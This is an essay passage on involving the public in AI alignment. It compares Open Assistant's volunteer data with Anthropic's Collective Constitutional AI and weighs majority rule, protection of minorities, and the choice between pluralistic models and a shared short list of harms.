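Open Assistant gave its volunteers the most direct influence on training data. A person who thought an answer needed a warning could write the warning, and the model could learn from those exact words. A participant in Anthropic's experiment could only suggest a general rule, and its effect depended on how the researchers interpreted it and how the model applied it.

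Neither kind of project gave outsiders a veto over the finished model. Anthropic's scoring rule came closest because it let a minority of participants keep a principle off the list, but it did not govern how Anthropic used the list.

Combining the two approaches looks feasible. A project could pay a representative sample to write and rank answers, as Open Assistant's volunteers did, and publish everything. It could also promise in advance to adopt the results unless it gave a public reason for each exception. The developer would still make the final decision, but outsiders could count the exceptions and judge the reasons.

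### Objections to asking the public

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes letting the public choose the goals and experts work out the rules that achieve them. Few voters have a view on how to fine-tune a model, so this is a sensible reply to people who think broad input is unworkable because so many choices are technical.

The division isn't always clear, because technical settings often contain value judgments. Ai2's engineers chose the cutoff for toxic text partly to keep enough data, but the cutoff also determined how much abusive text the model was trained on. A developer can still ask the public about the underlying choice in ordinary language, for example how many harmless questions a chatbot may refuse in order to prevent one dangerous answer. People can have a useful opinion about that without understanding fine-tuning.

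Another worry is that the public will override minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a step toward more democratic alignment, but also as a kind of majority rule. That second description leaves out the scoring rule, which would reject a principle that a large opinion group strongly opposed, even if most participants liked it.

The rule still protects only the groups that the software finds, and it found two. If 3 percent of participants object to a principle because it would harm them, their votes hardly affect either group's average. The rule can also work against minorities, because either group can block a principle meant to protect a minority. The researchers had suggested that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, but no such principle appears in the final constitution. Projects therefore need to fix some protections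 before any vote, as national constitutions usually do with basic rights. Somebody has to choose those protections too, but they can at least publish them and explain why the vote doesn't cover them.

The most attractive alternative to one agreed set of values is to let many models differ. A religious school and a sexual health clinic could reasonably want different answers to the same question. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults for different value systems. *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of about 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people, could help developers build these defaults. Several people often judged the same prompt, so developers can study their disagreements instead of averaging them away.

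Having a variety of models works well for tone, religion and most matters of taste, because a user who dislikes one model can choose another. It doesn't help people harmed by a model they never chose, such as the targets of fake nude images. It also works only if people can find and afford the alternatives, and Open Assistant's followers lost one when its free website closed.

A reasonable compromise is to agree on a short list of things no model should help with, mainly serious harm to other people, and let models differ on the rest. A representative public process would be most useful for deciding the short list, since nobody can escape the consequences by switching models. At present, each developer writes its own list, and hosts such as Hugging Face decide which models break the hosts' own lists.
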